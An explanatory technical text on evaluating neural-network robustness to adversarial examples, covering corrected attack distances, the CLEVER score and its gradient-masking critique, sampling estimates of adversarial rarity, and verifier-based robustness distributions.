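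An attacker can look for images that lie near a decision boundary but that the check fails to flag. For example, a classifier of one-pixel images with margin 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) returns "cat" when the pixel value x is below 0.75 and "dog" when it is above. With ε = 0.4, an attacker can move a dog at 0.8 to 0.45, where the classifier returns "cat". An exact check finds the boundary 0.3 away, within ε, and rejects the image. A check by FGSM accepts it, because the gradient at 0.45 is zero and the attack never moves. Random restarts would catch this image, but only because it has a single pixel.

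### Correcting attack distances

Marro and Lombardi think a heuristic check can still be useful because its errors on the UG100 networks are consistent, so its distances can be corrected. A cautious correction would use quantile fitting, which fits a line below all but a chosen share of the true distances. If 99% of the true distances are at least 0.9 times the attack's distance, the system could require an attack distance of more than ε/0.9, which is about 0.056 when ε = 0.05.

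The choice of attacks seems to matter more than their number for predicting the true distance. On MNIST, the basic iterative method, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge together predicted it almost as well as all seven attacks (an R² of 0.988 against 0.992). On CIFAR-10, the same three had an R² of 0.935 with slow settings and 0.993 with fast ones, so extra computation doesn't always make the errors more regular.

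When proving robustness takes too long, a corrected distance is a reasonable estimate of a classifier's robustness on ordinary images. It is more informative than reporting only that the attack failed, and anyone who has measured the estimate's errors can state how often it is likely to be wrong.

But the correction has to be fitted to true distances, which exact solvers can compute only for small networks, where the estimate is less needed. The UG100 networks are tiny, and the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 ones classify only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Using the correction on a modern classifier assumes that the errors stay the same as networks grow. DeepFool was the best single attack on those CIFAR-10 networks but did poorly in AttackBench, which suggests that the errors change. Marro and Lombardi say that their results are not guaranteed to hold for other data or for defended models.

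The calibrated distance is less reliable against an attacker, because a 1% error rate measured on ordinary test images applies only to similar images. Someone trying to get past the check will search for the images in that 1%, or for images unlike any in the calibration set. A high R² doesn't rule out such failures, because a few very large errors among thousands of accurate predictions barely change it. I would trust a calibrated distance for comparing networks long before trusting it to screen hostile inputs.

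### Estimating a lower bound from gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to measure robustness without an attack. Their score, CLEVER, starts from a local version of the Lipschitz certificate. Let g be the correct class's lead over one wrong class, and let L be the size of the steepest gradient of g anywhere within a distance R of the image. Then the wrong class cannot overtake within

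min(g(x)/L, R).

Taking the smallest such value over all wrong classes gives a certificate.

Nobody knows L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws random points near the image in batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with an upper end-point, to these maxima and uses the end-point as its estimate of L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the same procedure. CLEVER fits a curve instead of taking the largest gradient seen because the end-point can be higher than any gradient in the sample. The method is fast enough for ImageNet networks.

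Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters an ordinary, fragile network. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero at nearly every point that CLEVER samples. CLEVER therefore treats the output as constant and rates the network as highly robust.

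The certificate behind CLEVER requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a millionth of a one-pixel image's range, there is about a 98% chance that 20,000 random samples all miss them. The slope within the ramps is about a million times the original, so the true Lipschitz constant L would give a valid but tiny bound. Computer rounding can have a similar effect without a deliberate staircase, for instance when saturated units return a gradient of exactly zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

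Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know what is in their network. It is computed from the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities, and from many sampled points, which helps when gradients are masked only in a small region. For a staircase function or JPEG compression, they use BPDA and treat the operation's derivative as 1. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, either reducing the colours to 3 bits or applying JPEG compression. Both transformations hid the gradients, but they no longer raised the score. With random target classes, the average L2 score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with reduced colours, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

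This deals with the staircase when the designer knows it is there, but it doesn't restore the bound. In the earlier rounding defence, the margin is 0.35 minus the pixel value rounded to the nearest tenth. For an image at 0.24, the margin is 0.15 and BPDA gives a gradient of size 1, so the score is 0.15. The true distance is only 0.11, because every pixel value from 0.35 upwards rounds to 0.4 or more, which makes the margin negative.

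CLEVER can also fail on a network with no staircase. The earlier classifier with margin 1 − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5), where s is the smallest of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, is an example. The L∞ distance from the all-zeros input to the boundary is 0.75. Only about one random point in a million has a non-zero gradient, so 20,000 samples will probably include none, in which case CLEVER returns its cap of 1. BPDA has no unusable derivative to replace, and backpropagation works correctly at every sampled point.

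Weng and colleagues also point out that the scores were below the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, as a lower bound should be. On a CIFAR-10 network with random targets, for example, the average score was 0.049 and the attack's average distance was 0.264. This is a useful sanity check, but both the score and the attack's distance could be above the true distance. Their second version of CLEVER adds the network's curvature to the formula, but the same objection applies because it also estimates the largest curvature from samples.

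### How rare are adversarial examples?

Random sampling supports a claim about the share of nearby inputs that are adversarial. If 3,000 points drawn at random from the permitted region all keep the label, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the region is adversarial. A failed PGD run doesn't justify the same claim, because PGD doesn't choose its points at random.

*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a property that requires the share of adversarial inputs in a region to stay below a chosen bound. The ε refers to this share, not to a distance. Deciding exactly whether a network has the property is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, but a sampling algorithm can decide it quickly with an error probability that the user sets.

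Plain sampling needs too many points when violations are very rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses multilevel splitting, which works in stages. Each stage keeps the points whose margin is below a new, lower threshold and generates more points like them. If a tenth of the points pass each of nine stages, the estimated share of violations is one in a billion.

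For the classifier with ten input variables, roughly one input in a billion is adversarial. That may be safe enough for random sensor noise, but an attacker needs only one such input and doesn't have to find it by chance. A low share is therefore evidence that accidental failures are rare, but it doesn't establish whether the classifier is locally robust. Reporting that a property holds is a stronger claim, and the competition tool SobolBox did so after its search failed to find a counterexample.

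### Measuring the largest safe change for each image

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) collects the robustness proofs that attack distances would need to predict to serve as evidence of robustness. For each correctly classified image, it estimates the critical ε, the largest L∞ limit on the perturbation at which the classifier is locally robust. These values, collected over many images, form the network's robustness distribution.

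They find each value by binary search with a complete verifier, on a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, they record 0.003. A query can take an hour, so they run several at once. A proof of robustness at one limit also covers every smaller limit, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger limit, so they can cancel any running query whose answer is already implied. With two queries at a time, each image took an average of 12 queries and about three and a half hours of processor time.

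The method worked well on 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, with time-outs and memory failures adding uncertainty in only 61 of 2,301 cases. As with attacked accuracy, the ranking of networks depended on the perturbation limit ε. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust at every training image tested and another at 93% of them. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with the first robust at 49% and the second at 66%.

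For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. This doesn't confirm that the values are log-normal, and the same test rejected that distribution for most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks. If the values are log-normal, a modest sample can describe a network fairly well. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) uses the distribution to estimate the limit at which a chosen share of images, such as 95%, remain robust. About 100 verified images were enough to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, compared with 200 without the log-normal assumption.

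Attack distances would give these distributions much faster. UG100 showed that they predict exact values well where those exist, but on larger or adversarially trained networks the verifier often can't compute exact values to compare them with. For a PGD-trained traffic-sign network, failed verifier queries left extra uncertainty for 85% of images, and the average gap between the largest perturbation limit proved robust and the smallest with a counterexample was 0.029, or more than seven steps in an 8-bit image. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, no query finished on 62% of images.

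Exact critical values from a smaller network are a poor substitute for those of a larger one, because an image that is hard to attack on one network may be easy to attack on another. Bosman and colleagues compared the critical values of the same test images across their 12 MNIST networks and found an average rank correlation of only 0.39.

Distance estimates that are accurate for most images can still give a misleading summary. Suppose that among 100 images, six have a true boundary distance of 0.01 and the rest have distances of 0.03 or more. If no more than 5% may fail, the largest acceptable perturbation limit is about 0.01. An attack that finds the exact distance for 99 images but reports 0.03 for one of the six raises that limit to 0.03, while the average distance rises by only 0.0002.
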